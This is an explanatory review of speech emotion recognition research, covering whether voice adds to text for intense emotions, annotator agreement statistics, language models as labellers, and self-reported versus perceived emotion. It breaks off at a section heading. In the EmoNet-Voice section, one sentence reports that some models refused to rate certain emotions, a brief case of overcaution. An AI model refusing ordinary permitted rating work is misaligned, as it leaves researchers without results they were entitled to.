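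Making a voice more expressive can lead listeners to mistake happiness for anger. The software in *SEER* (2026) strengthens the emotion in speech for people with cochlear implants, which transmit sound in much less detail than a healthy ear does. In one test with simulated implant sound, the software raised the share of happy clips that listeners recognized from 32% to 42%, but it also raised the share they called angry from 1% to 15%. More listeners could hear that the speaker felt something, and some of them chose the wrong emotion.

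A yell may also leave the specific emotion unclear. *Toward Natural Emotional Text-To-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression Control* (2026) describes a system that adds sounds such as yells to synthetic speech. Listeners recognised its angry speech 64% of the time and its sad speech 98% of the time. The paper suggests that a yell signals high activation in general, so it doesn't immediately convey anger.

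Studies of high-activation emotions are a poor substitute for studies of intense ones. In the Dutch and Korean experiment, listeners rated high-activation emotions as more intense by about 0.67 points on the four-point scale. But pride, which Liang and colleagues class as high in activation, got lower average intensity ratings than sadness, which they class as low. This was true for both groups of listeners and both sets of recordings.

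Some of the 0.67-point difference also comes from the choice of categories. Anger counts as a high-activation emotion in this experiment and irritation as a low-activation one. But irritation is close to mild anger, so comparing the two will make activation and intensity appear to rise together.

### EmoNet-Voice and machine results by emotion

*EMONET-VOICE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested audio models on 40 emotions, far more than most datasets cover. Its benchmark has 12,600 synthetic clips in four languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model generated them in the role of an actor at an audition, performing a text designed to evoke a given emotion. At least two of six annotators, all with psychology degrees, rated each clip. They gave a 0 if they did not hear the emotion in question, 1 if it was mild and 2 if it was intense.

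Seven models then rated the same emotions on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the average correlation between their ratings and the experts' ratings for selected emotions. Some models refused to rate certain emotions, so some averages cover fewer than seven models.

| Emotion | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Teasing | 0.62 |
| Embarrassment | 0.59 |
| Anger | 0.54 |
| Shame | 0.47 |
| Sadness | 0.46 |
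| Fear | 0.41 |
| Elation | 0.40 |
| Contentment | 0.15 |
| Emotional numbness | 0.12 |
| Concentration | 0.12 |

Schuhmann and colleagues conclude that models detect high-activation emotions more easily. Anger's high score and concentration's low score fit this conclusion, but the middle of the table does not, because shame and sadness score higher there than fear and elation. Embarrassment also scores very well, though it is not an obvious case of high activation.

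The actors' words may explain some of this. An actor performing embarrassment probably says embarrassing things, and the models can use those words as well as the tone. The benchmark results don't include a text-only baseline, so they can't show how much the models used the tone. They also can't show whether intense clips were easier than mild ones, because each correlation covers all intensity levels of an emotion.

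Another possible explanation is how consistently the experts rated each emotion. Schuhmann and colleagues say that models did best on emotions the experts agreed about. That is plausible, since no model can closely match inconsistent ratings, but they report strong agreement on concentration in one passage and substantial disagreement in another.

### Gains from voice by emotion

A few studies compare text alone with text plus voice for each emotion. *An Empirical Study and Improvement for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wu, Lu and Dai, 2023) used 5,531 utterances from IEMOCAP and kept one of its five recording sessions for testing. The clip counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

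| Emotion | Test clips | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, text and voice | Gain from voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angry | 170 | 75.9% | 88.2% | +12.4 |
| Neutral | 384 | 71.9% | 76.6% | +4.7 |
| Happy or excited | 443 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0.0 |
| Sad | 245 | 90.6% | 89.4% | −1.2 |

Voice helps most with anger, as we would expect if it helped most with intense emotions. But it helps second most with neutral speech, which should be the least intense, and it adds nothing for happy and excited speakers. A simpler explanation is that voice helps most where text alone does poorly. The text-only baseline already identified about 90% of the happy and sad clips, which left little room for improvement, but it did much worse on angry and neutral ones.

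The gain for anger also depends on the training method. The figures in the table come from a system that learned to predict the emotion from text alone, from voice alone, and from both together. When Wu, Lu and Dai trained the system to predict only from both together, its accuracy on angry clips was 81.2%, and the gain fell to 5.3 points.

In the podcast results from Dutta and colleagues, voice also helped most with anger. Unlike in the earlier results, it helped with happiness too. Recognition of fear and surprise changed little, although both are usually high in activation. The benefit for anger is therefore fairly consistent across acted and spontaneous speech, but it doesn't extend to high-activation emotions in general.

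In one test, voice seems to have helped mainly with neutral speech. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio and Video Mislead*, tested three ready-made models on 2,610 lines from MELD and 7,380 from IEMOCAP. Each model received the transcript and up to ten earlier lines, with or without the recording. Adding the recording raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and dataset, and four of the gains were statistically significant. With Qwen2.5-Omni on MELD, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.2% (not significant), while average recall across the emotions fell from 44.0% to 42.4%, so the model must have improved on common labels and got worse on rarer ones. About half of MELD is neutral, so most of the improvement was probably on neutral lines.

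If the value of voice depended strongly on the emotion, weighting voice differently for each emotion should improve recognition. Marín, Marí and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations via Class-Wise Adaptive Modality Fusion*, partly on the idea that audio may be especially informative for high-activation emotions. Their weighting improved weighted F1 by 0.17 points on MELD and 0.25 on IEMOCAP. These gains are very small, but the gate it replaced could already change its weights from one utterance to the next.

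Jing and Laban suggest that how much voice helps depends on how distinctive an emotion sounds. In their three datasets, greater divergence between words and voice went with fewer errors for anger and sadness wherever the effect was significant, and they describe these two emotions as having the most characteristic tone. Anger and sadness are far apart in activation, so activation can't explain the pattern. But the estimates combine tests with and without the recording, so they are weak evidence about what voice adds.

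All these results are grouped by emotion, and each category mixes intensities. "Angry" covers both an irritated sigh and screaming, so a gain of 12 points for anger could come from either.

Some evidence also comes from a task built on Hume-Vidmimic2, in which systems predict how intense each of six emotions is. *Semantic Matters* (2025) reports that text gave the best predictions of any single input and that adding audio to other inputs often made predictions worse. The audio model overestimated the intensity of four of the six emotions. Text's advantage over audio on this task is the opposite of what the intensity argument would suggest.

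### Why fixed sentences cannot settle it

CREMA-D is poorly suited to this question, even though its actors performed emotions at low, medium and high intensity. They used only 12 fixed sentences, so a text-only classifier can do little better than guess at any intensity, as with RAVDESS.

When researchers fix the words, a text-only baseline scores the same on low-intensity and high-intensity clips. Suppose it scores 17% on both, which is chance for six emotions, while a text-and-voice classifier scores 50% on low-intensity clips and 70% on high-intensity ones. Adding voice then appears to gain 33 points at low intensity and 53 at high intensity, but the 20-point difference between those gains is just the improvement in the text-and-voice score.

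Now suppose the speakers choose their own words, which become more revealing as the emotion gets stronger. The baseline might score 30% at low intensity and 55% at high intensity. If the text-and-voice scores are still 50% and 70%, voice adds 20 points at low intensity and 15 at high intensity, so it helps slightly less with intense emotions.

Many smaller datasets have the same problem. Kaloga and Kodrasi list several, including CaFE, which has 936 recordings of six French sentences. The meaningless sentence in the Dutch and Korean study and the wordless sounds in the study by Holz and colleagues are more extreme cases. All of them can show how well people or machines interpret a voice, but not how much the voice adds to words the speaker chose.

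### Separating intensity from clearer labels

Even with natural speech, a larger gain from voice for intense clips could be misleading, because annotators label those clips more consistently. In the study by Juslin and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement among listeners was 0.43 for high-intensity clips and 0.17 for low-intensity ones.

Suppose there is an emotion that most people would hear in each clip if enough of them listened. A text-only classifier identifies it 50% of the time and a text-and-voice classifier 60% of the time, whatever the intensity. The real gain is always 10 points. With only a few annotators, though, the label matches this emotion for 90% of strong clips and 60% of mild ones. If neither classifier ever matches a wrong label by luck, the scores are:

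| Clips | Text | Text and voice | Measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 0.9 × 50 = 45% | 0.9 × 60 = 54% | 9 points |
| Mild | 0.6 × 50 = 30% | 0.6 × 60 = 36% | 6 points |

Voice appears to help half as much again with strong emotions, although the only difference is in the labels.

Many researchers leave out clips without a clear majority label, which creates another distortion. This removes more mild clips than strong ones, and the mild clips that remain are unusually clear. They may be the clips whose tone was easiest to interpret, which would make the gain from voice for mild emotions look too large.

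An experiment that crosses intensity with the type of input could separate these effects. It would work like this:

1. Speakers express several emotions in their own words, each at four levels from mild to extreme, and record which emotion they mean to express.
2. One group of people rates the intensity of each clip and a separate group labels its emotion, so that a listener who is sure of the emotion doesn't also decide how intense it was.
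3. Researchers balance the emotions across the levels, so that the strong clips aren't mostly anger.
4. They train a text-only classifier and a comparable text-and-voice classifier several times and test both on every clip.
5. They compare the gain from voice at different levels. For strong and mild clips, the quantity of interest is

D = (TV_strong − T_strong) − (TV_mild − T_mild)

where T is the score with text and TV the score with text and voice. If D is positive, voice helps more with the strong clips.

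The researchers would then recalculate D twice, first using only clips with similar agreement among annotators, and then using the intended labels, which are just as consistent for mild emotions. If D stays positive both times, intensity is the likely cause, but if it disappears, the labels probably produced the original positive D. Including the extreme level would also show whether the fall that Holz and colleagues found in wordless sounds occurs in speech.

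The experiment would need far more clips than the 20 at each level that Juslin and colleagues had. If exactly one of the two classifiers is right on a fifth of the clips, it would take about 1,250 clips at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the gains.

An easier first step would be to run a text-only model on the transcripts of EmoNet-Voice, which already has intensity ratings for thousands of clips. This would give a first estimate of how much voice adds at different intensities, though the result might not carry over to real conversations because the speech is synthetic and acted.

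## How far annotators agree with one another

Annotators who label emotion in conversation agree more often than chance, but usually not by much. On four widely used sets of dialogue, chance-corrected agreement ranges from 0.14 to 0.43, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A 2026 set of Vietnamese speech reaches 0.86, but its annotators chose from only three emotions, and its creators refined or removed ambiguous clips. When annotators disagree, some researchers treat the minority votes as mistakes, while others think listeners can reasonably hear the same clip in different ways.

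### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators chose the same label. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two people who label clips "angry" or "calm" by tossing coins will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Cohen's kappa is suited to two annotators who label the same clips and pick one category per clip.

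Fleiss' kappa extends the formula to three or more annotators. Every clip needs the same number of votes, but different people can label different clips, which suits crowd work. Here, p_o is the share of vote pairs that match, averaged over the clips, and p_e depends on how often the whole group uses each category.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even when some votes are missing. It is also well suited to scales such as valence and activation, because it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as closer than ratings of 1 and 5.

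Suppose three people label four clips as angry, sad or neutral.

| Clip | Angry | Sad | Neutral | Pairs of votes that match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 = 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 3 = 0.333 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 = 0.333 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 = 1 |

The observed agreement is 0.667, the average of the last column. Of the 12 votes, five are for angry, three for sad and four for neutral, so chance agreement is (5/12)² + (3/12)² + (4/12)² = 0.347. Fleiss' kappa is (0.667 − 0.347) / (1 − 0.347), or about 0.49. The annotators achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

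Krippendorff's alpha for the same votes is about 0.53. It is slightly higher because its chance calculation never pairs a vote with itself, which makes little difference in a large dataset.

Many papers describe agreement values from 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. These names are only a convention and don't reflect how hard the task was.

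### Published values

The original papers report Fleiss' kappas of about 0.27 for IEMOCAP and about 0.43 for MELD. The Vietnamese set comes from *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026). The other two values in the table come from *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026).

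| Dataset | Emotions to choose from | Measure | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EmoryNLP, dialogue from *Friends* | 7 | Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs | 0.14 |
| IEMOCAP, acted dialogues | 9, plus "other" | Fleiss' kappa | 0.27 |
| DailyDialog, everyday two-person exchanges | 7 | Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs | 0.29 |
| MELD, dialogue from *Friends* | 7 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.43 |
| Vietnamese films, shows and interviews | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.86 |

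Ben Khalifa and colleagues had four people relabel 200 utterances from each of the first four datasets and counted the original label as a fifth vote. They report kappas of 0.27 for IEMOCAP and 0.43 for MELD, the same values as the original papers. An exact match would be surprising, because the new study used different annotators, a much smaller sample and a different version of kappa. They may have copied the published values, in which case their figures for these two datasets don't independently confirm the original results.

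Another way to describe agreement is to count the clips without a winning label. Chou (2024) did this in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* under two rules, plurality and majority. A majority label needs more than half of the votes.

| Dataset | Clips with no majority label | Clips with no plurality label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP-IMPROV | 9.2% | 4.6% |
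| IEMOCAP | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| CREMA-D | 35.8% | 8.6% |
| MSP-Podcast | 44.8% | 19.9% |

Annotator agreement looks slightly lower in CREMA-D than in IEMOCAP under the majority rule but much higher under the plurality rule.

A plurality label can also reflect very little agreement. If five annotators split 2–1–1–1, the clip gets the label two of them chose, although only one of the ten possible pairs of annotators agreed. A classifier that predicts one of the other three labels is scored as wrong.

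### Why the values cannot be ranked

Kappa depends on the task as much as on the annotators, so the difference in kappa does not mean that the Vietnamese annotators were twice as good as those who labelled MELD.

Annotators usually agree more when there are fewer categories. If the researchers in the four-clip example merged "sad" and "neutral" into "not angry", kappa would rise from 0.49 to 0.66 without any annotator changing a judgment. Weigle (2026), in *Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment*, found that six people rating 100 tweets agreed more on whether a tweet was negative than on whether it was negative, neutral or positive.

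The mix of emotions also affects kappa, because chance agreement is higher when one label dominates, and annotators then need higher raw agreement to reach the same kappa. About 83% of DailyDialog is neutral, so two people who used the labels in those proportions would agree 69% of the time by chance. Annotators would have to agree on about 78% of utterances to reach a kappa of 0.29. With six equally common emotions, chance agreement is only 17%, and a raw agreement of 41% gives the same kappa.

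Clip selection can raise agreement. In the worked example, removing the third clip, on which the vote was split between sad and neutral, raises kappa to 0.61. Nguyen and colleagues settled disagreements by re-evaluating clips or adding annotators, and they refined or removed ambiguous clips. If they calculated kappa after these changes, their 0.86 applies only to the remaining clips, and agreement on emotional speech in general would probably be lower.

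Training also makes annotators agree more, as it probably did with the MSP-Podcast students. *Switchboard-Affect* (2025) describes a trained crowd that received written definitions before labelling natural conversations. Shared definitions reduce confusion over what "contempt" covers, but they also lead people to use the same cues, whether or not those cues reveal what a speaker feels.

The Vietnamese guidelines are more specific than most, describing calm speech as having stable pitch, angry speech as louder and higher, and panic as highly variable in pitch, energy and speaking rate. Annotators who follow them are partly reporting the acoustic features that a classifier then measures. With the language model Qwen2.5-7B, Nguyen and colleagues report an accuracy of 44.1% from transcripts and 85.8% from their full system. Some of that gap comes from the guidelines, and some from comparing a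 text model that wasn't trained on the dataset with a system that includes a classifier trained on it.

Agreement also depends on whether annotators read, heard or saw the clip. Sound, video or earlier lines often resolve an ambiguity, as with Chandler's line about the man who fell asleep, but they can also create one, as when someone says a cheerful sentence with a miserable face. Ben Khalifa and colleagues say that their annotators had "multimodal information" for MELD and mention none for the other three datasets, which may partly explain why MELD has the highest kappa of the four.

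### Relabelling the conversation benchmarks

Ben Khalifa and colleagues found strong agreement among annotators on only 35% of utterances. Strong agreement seems to mean at least four matching labels out of five. Most of the utterances with strong agreement were neutral. Fear, disgust and sadness appeared mainly among those with three or fewer matching labels.

The 35% may understate how much annotators agree on ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose their samples to include every emotion. A random sample of DailyDialog would be mostly neutral, and people seem to agree most on neutral lines.

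The researchers then looked for the causes. For 100 utterances per dataset, they recorded whether the speaker's intention was clear, whether there was more than one intention, whether the surrounding dialogue made the emotion clear, whether the utterance contained an emotional word, and how strong the punctuation was. Utterances with two or three matching labels mostly had unclear or competing intentions and no emotional words.

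Ben Khalifa and colleagues also trained a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of simple questions, to predict from these cues whether agreement was low, medium or high. It was right 84% of the time on MELD, 76% on DailyDialog, 68% on IEMOCAP and 58% on EmoryNLP. They conclude that disagreement isn't random.

The evidence for this is weaker than the 84% accuracy suggests. Only about 25 of the 100 utterances were used for testing, so 84% is roughly 21 correct answers. Most utterances fell into the medium group, so a program that always answered "medium" would also be right more than half the time. The lines on which all five labels differed had clearer intentions and context, which is the reverse of what we would expect if unclear intentions caused disagreement, though there may have been too few of these lines to conclude much.

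### When annotators can choose several emotions

Some disagreement comes from forcing annotators to pick one emotion. A listener who hears both anger and sadness has to drop one, and two listeners with the same impression may drop different ones.

Ohman and Koufakou (2026) removed that restriction in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*. Three research assistants read Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and labelled each of its 1,677 sentences with up to three of eight emotions. They could also add emotions of their own.

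Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa don't fit data in which annotators can choose several emotions at once, because both assume that choosing one category rules out the others. Researchers can instead treat each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question. Ohman and Koufakou report that Krippendorff's alpha calculated this way ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. They use these values to show how poorly such statistics suit multilabel emotions, though reviewers often ask for them.

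They prefer F1, the measure used to score classifiers. For two annotators and one emotion,

F1 = 2 × sentences both marked / (sentences the first marked + sentences the second marked)

Sentences that neither person marked don't count, so annotators get no credit for agreeing that most sentences contain no disgust.

The two annotators who labelled most of the book chose the same main emotion 42% of the time and shared at least one emotion 62% of the time, but overlap is also more likely by chance. Each annotator gave about two emotions per sentence. If both picked two of the eight emotions at random, they would overlap 46% of the time, whereas random main emotions would match only 12.5% of the time. A rough correction for chance gives about 0.29 for overlap and 0.34 for main emotions, so counting overlap doesn't reveal any additional agreement here.

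Two annotators can read a sentence similarly even when their labels differ. For "Chew it well, he thought, and get all the juices", one annotator chose disgust, anger and anticipation, while another chose anger and anticipation and added determination. For a different sentence, one chose anticipation and fear, and the other wrote "pessimism". A statistic limited to the eight fixed emotions counts that second pair as a complete disagreement, although the two readings are close.

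Counting annotators' secondary emotions as well as their main one also makes a majority label less common. In Chou's figures for MSP-Podcast, doing so raises the share of clips with no majority label from 45% to 92%. Suppose five people all mark anger and each adds one other emotion. Anger then has five of the ten votes, exactly half, so it has no majority even though all five people marked it.

### Mistakes or real ambiguity

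Chou argues that minority votes often reflect what some listeners really hear, and that dropping them makes the test set artificially easy. This departs from the traditional view that a clip has one correct label and that minority votes are noise. Ben Khalifa and colleagues go further and attribute many apparent model errors to ambiguous utterances.

Some disagreement between annotators comes from bad labelling, and some from real differences in interpretation. Suspected bots, for example, labelled whole batches of podcast clips "happy". Chou lists several causes of disagreement, including lack of interest in giving accurate labels, differences in background, and differences in context. Lack of interest is a reason to remove an annotator, but a difference in background may be a reason to recruit more people who share that background.

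One of the Hemingway annotators seems to have worked carelessly. She gave a main emotion to only 184 of the 1,677 sentences, and they weren't the ones with obvious, strong emotion. She left most of the rest blank, although "no emotion" was an available answer, and she had left similar gaps in other research tasks. Her average F1 with each of the other annotators was about 0.08 when her blanks were counted as "no", but 0.38 to 0.39 on the sentences she labeled. Ohman and Koufakou therefore treat her blanks as missing data. This seems right, although the higher figure also excludes any sentence in which she saw no emotion.

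The pattern of the remaining disagreement suggests ambiguity rather than carelessness. The Hemingway annotators often confused fear with anticipation and anger with disgust, whereas careless clicking would spread the errors over all eight emotions. But vague definitions could produce the same pattern, if nobody had explained how to tell anger from disgust.

Chou found that a system with a separate model for each annotator predicted the consensus label better than a standard one. This suggests that annotators' unusual answers are not purely random, because a model could not learn anything from random answers. However, the extra models also make the system larger, which could account for some of the improvement.

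Vote counts alone can't show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they hear different emotions. If 80% of people label a clip angry and 20% label it sad, everyone may hear anger but press the wrong button a fifth of the time, or four fifths may hear anger and one fifth sadness, with nobody making mistakes. In both cases, two people chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so every agreement statistic is the same.

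Asking the same people to label the clips again would show whether the split comes from slips or from stable differences in perception. Each person would match their own earlier answer only 68% of the time if it comes from slips, but every time if it comes from stable differences. The second session would have to come weeks later, so that people don't just remember their answers. Real clips would probably fall between these two cases, and the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others would estimate how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences in perception.

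Researchers could also play annotators the previous minute of conversation. If the votes then converge, the clip was missing context. It is hard to defend calling the minority wrong if the votes stay split after annotators have heard the context, understood the definitions and given the same answers when asked again.

### What averaging more raters achieves

Whatever the cause of the disagreement, averaging more ratings makes a label more stable. If r is the reliability of one person's rating, the reliability of an average over k people is

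R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Predicting Emotion Intensity in Polish Political Texts* (2024), averaging several people's ratings made them much more reliable. The reliability of a single rater ranged from 0.29 for activation to 0.60 for valence, while that of averaged ratings ranged from 0.63 for fear to 0.88 for valence. The two valence figures are consistent with averaging about five people's ratings, since 5 × 0.60 / (1 + 4 × 0.60) = 0.88. By the same formula, averaging 50 people's ratings would raise the reliability for activation to about 0.95.

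Reliability in this sense means that a new panel of similar people would give nearly the same average, even if that average doesn't match what the speaker feels. Suppose a man with a naturally loud, clipped voice is slightly annoyed, a 2 on a seven-point anger scale. Listeners tend to hear him as a 4, and their individual ratings scatter around that with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average is about 0.67 with five ratings and 0.15 with 100. The larger panel's average is more precise but still close to 4, because averaging reduces the errors that differ from person to person but not the error they share.

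Two panels can each be consistent and still measure different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes a case in which three experts and five crowd workers rated the same 1,600 text summaries. A language model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers'. The paper's explanation is that the crowd workers consistently measured something else, rather than rating carelessly. The same could happen with emotion if one panel judged how angry a voice sounds and another judged how angry the speaker probably is. Collecting more votes would not show whether either panel's ratings match the speaker's own report.

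### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models to label emotion, because models are cheap and can answer the same question many times. Those repeated answers make it easy to measure self-agreement, which is rarely practical with people. But a model's self-agreement depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

Suppose a model gives anger a probability of 0.55 and disgust 0.45. At a temperature of zero, it answers "anger" every time. If it instead samples answers according to those probabilities, two answers match only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so consistent answers at temperature zero don't show that the model gave one label a high probability.

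In *LLMs for Reliable and Robust Emotion Annotations in Financial Corpora*, Brunner (2026) measured this kind of consistency in company earnings calls, where executives present results and answer questions. There is no gold standard for what the executives felt. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o first summarised the prepared remarks, then used the summary to help label each utterance and explained its choice. Brunner compared ten configurations, varying the temperature and whether the prompt included acoustic features.

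At low temperatures, the labels were stable and the explanations stayed close to the transcript. Explanations tended to be more alike when the labels agreed, but the link was weak. The stability is partly due to the low temperature, which reduces variation by design, so it is little evidence that the labels are right.

Brunner also asked graduate students with relevant expertise which annotations they preferred. They slightly favoured the low-temperature system, though the order in which they saw the options may have influenced them. They had no reliable preference between annotations made with and without acoustic features. Their preferences are weak evidence about the value of voice, because people can prefer a wrong label if it is well explained, and there was no gold standard for measuring accuracy.

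A model may give different answers to the same input, even at zero temperature. *Randomness in large language models* (Vilhuber, 2026) lists silent model updates, numerical rounding and the routing of requests between parts of a model as other sources of variation, and recommends treating each answer as one draw from a distribution. A study in which a model labels each clip only once can't measure how much its answers vary.

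Agreement between different models is a harder test than a model's agreement with itself. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts for empathy twice and reached an alpha of 0.99 with itself. Alpha between two different models was 0.80, and agreement with crowd workers was notably lower. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compared three newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 705 client turns from counselling conversations. Cohen's kappa for pairs of models ranged from 0.62 to 0.68 for the exact emotion and from 0.67 to 0.79 for whether it was positive or negative.

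Models may agree more with each other than with people partly because crowd labels are noisy, as the empathy study suggests. But models trained on much of the same text can also share biases, which lead them to agree when they are wrong. When Ben Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models their relabelled dialogues, the models agreed on 59% to 69% of predictions, depending on the dataset. Between 76% and 86% of the predictions they agreed on were neutral or positive, and the models repeatedly mistook fear and disgust for more common emotions. A panel of such models would produce very stable labels but would consistently miss fear in the same speakers.

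## Whether annotators' labels match what speakers report feeling

Most researchers who have collected both annotators' labels and speakers' own reports find that annotators agree with one another more than with the speaker. The mismatch between annotators and speakers is modest when actors rate videos of their own performances, and much larger when people rate themselves just after speaking naturally.

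Reliability is how consistently annotators give the same label, and validity is whether the label measures what researchers take it to measure. Suppose five listeners all say that a woman on the phone sounds calm, and she later says she was terrified and hiding it. Their label is reliable and is good evidence of how she sounded, but it is wrong about how she felt.

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, found something similar in written customer service. They had 179 people chat in Dutch with a supposedly automated agent whose replies a person actually wrote. Participants later labelled the emotions in their first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled one conversation from each participant.

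The annotators agreed almost perfectly on gratitude, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.96, but participants reported gratitude in only about a third of the messages that annotators called grateful. Of the messages that a participant or an annotator marked as grateful, both marked 28% and the annotator alone marked 56%. People often write "thank you" out of politeness, and the annotators probably relied on such phrases. The participants were also playing customers in invented situations, so they may have had little to be grateful for.

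Across all emotions, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61 among the annotators but averaged 0.21 between an annotator and a participant. Some of this difference may come from practice with the labels, since one annotator was the paper's main author and all three labelled far more messages than any participant did.

### Actors who rated their own performances

Six of the IEMOCAP actors watched their improvised scenes and labelled them with the same tools as the outside listeners. Busso and Narayanan compared the two sets of labels in *The expression and perception of emotions* (2008). On average, the actors matched the listeners' majority label 60% of the time, while individual listeners matched it 79% of the time. The actors' individual rates ranged from 44% to 79%.

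Busso and Narayanan point out that this comparison favours the listeners, because only the listeners' votes decided the majority label. With three votes per turn, at least two must match any majority label, so the listeners' average can't fall below 67%. An average of 79% would mean that all three agreed on about 37% of turns and only two on the other 63%.

A fairer method is to compare each listener with the other two, using only turns on which those two agree. By the same arithmetic, the listener would match them about 64% of the time, close to the actors' 60%. This estimate is rough because listeners could choose several labels and the two figures cover slightly different turns, but it suggests that much of the 19-point gap comes from how matches were scored.

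Busso and Narayanan also measured how each person's labels changed the group's kappa. Adding an actor's labels lowered it in all six cases, by 0.022 on average. Adding a listener's labels raised it in four of six cases, and the average change across all six was an increase of 0.009. But the listener who had rated the most turns lowered kappa by 0.028, a larger drop than four of the actors caused. A second measure, based on the spread of the votes, did show a significant difference between actors and listeners.

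The actors chose "other" for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for the listeners, and wrote their own labels, such as "irritation" and "shocked". If a listener chose anger and the actor wrote "irritation", the labels counted as different, although both may have noticed the same emotion.

Ratings of valence, activation and dominance depend less on vocabulary. On these scales, Busso and Narayanan found no significant difference between actors and listeners in average distance from the other raters (1.30 for actors, 1.34 for listeners, p = 0.115). The test could easily have missed a real difference, though, because only two listeners rated the scales. Each listener's comparison group also included the actor, so unusual ratings from the actor would have increased the listener's distance too.

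El-Tawil and colleagues later compared the actors' ratings with the listeners' and found that they agreed fairly well about valence, with a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.78, but less well about activation, with a CCC of 0.56.

In *Automatic Recognition of Self-Reported and Perceived Emotion* (2016), Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost tested whether a classifier does better when it learns self-reported and perceived labels together. They used 967 IEMOCAP utterances and treated each of five emotions as a yes-or-no question. The actors' and listeners' answers matched 88% of the time.

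The 88% match overstates how often the listeners and the actor chose the same emotion, because two people who each choose a different emotion still give matching answers to three of the five questions, or 60%. If everyone chose exactly one emotion, an 88% match would mean that they chose the same one for about 70% of utterances. When all three listeners agreed, the match was 92%. By the same calculation, even a unanimous label might differ from the actor's own label for roughly one utterance in five.

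Training a model to predict both labels at once helped only a little. With sound and facial movement as input, and features learned beforehand without labels, F1 rose from 57.8 to 58.8 for self-reports and from 58.4 to 58.5 for perceived labels. The main effect was that the two predictions were more often both right or both wrong.

That may be a disadvantage when the labels really differ. Actors gave more than one emotion to 14% of utterances, and for these the match between their labels and listeners' labels fell to 75%. Zhang and colleagues' full system predicted the self-reports for these utterances worse than their simplest system did, with an F1 of 58.2 compared with 61.8.

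### People playing a video game

Actors try to make their emotions visible, so matching the self-reports of people who aren't acting is a harder test for annotators. *Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech* (Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2009) used recordings of 28 people playing the shooting game *Unreal Tournament* in pairs. The researchers provoked reactions with sudden monsters and faulty mouse controls. Afterwards, the players watched the recordings and, every 10 seconds, rated how they had felt. Six observers rated 2,400 short clips, with three observers per clip.

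An earlier paper from the same project, *Assessing agreement of observer- and self-annotations in spontaneous multimodal emotion data* (2008), reports agreement of 0.32 to 0.52 among observers and somewhat lower agreement between observers and players. In the 2009 study, alpha between the players' ratings and the observers' average was 0.36 for valence and 0.27 for activation.

Truong and colleagues then trained one set of models on the players' ratings and another on the observers', using only acoustic features.

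| Scale | Whose ratings | Correlation with predictions | Average error | Average error if always neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | Players | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Activation | Observers | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Valence | Players | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Valence | Observers | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Predictions from voice matched observers' ratings about twice as well as they matched players' ratings. For players' valence ratings, the average error was no lower than it would be from always predicting "neutral".

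The players may have had feelings that their voices didn't reveal, but noise in their ratings could also explain this. Each player label was a single rating, whereas each observer label averaged three. The players couldn't pause the video, and the researchers had to match each rating to speech that began as much as three seconds away. Unlike the observers, the players also saw the game screen while rating.

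Noise lowers any correlation between two sets of ratings. If r is the correlation without noise, and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets, then

observed correlation = r × √(R₁ × R₂)

Suppose the true correlation between felt and perceived activation is 0.6, and the reliabilities of the two ratings are 0.5 and 0.7. The observed correlation would be 0.6 × √0.35, or about 0.35. Truong and colleagues found 0.33. They couldn't measure how consistently the players rated themselves, but when observers rated the same clips twice, the alpha between their two sets of ratings was only 0.48 for activation, compared with 0.80 for valence. At least for activation, noise in the ratings probably explains much of the mismatch.

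### Authors of social media posts

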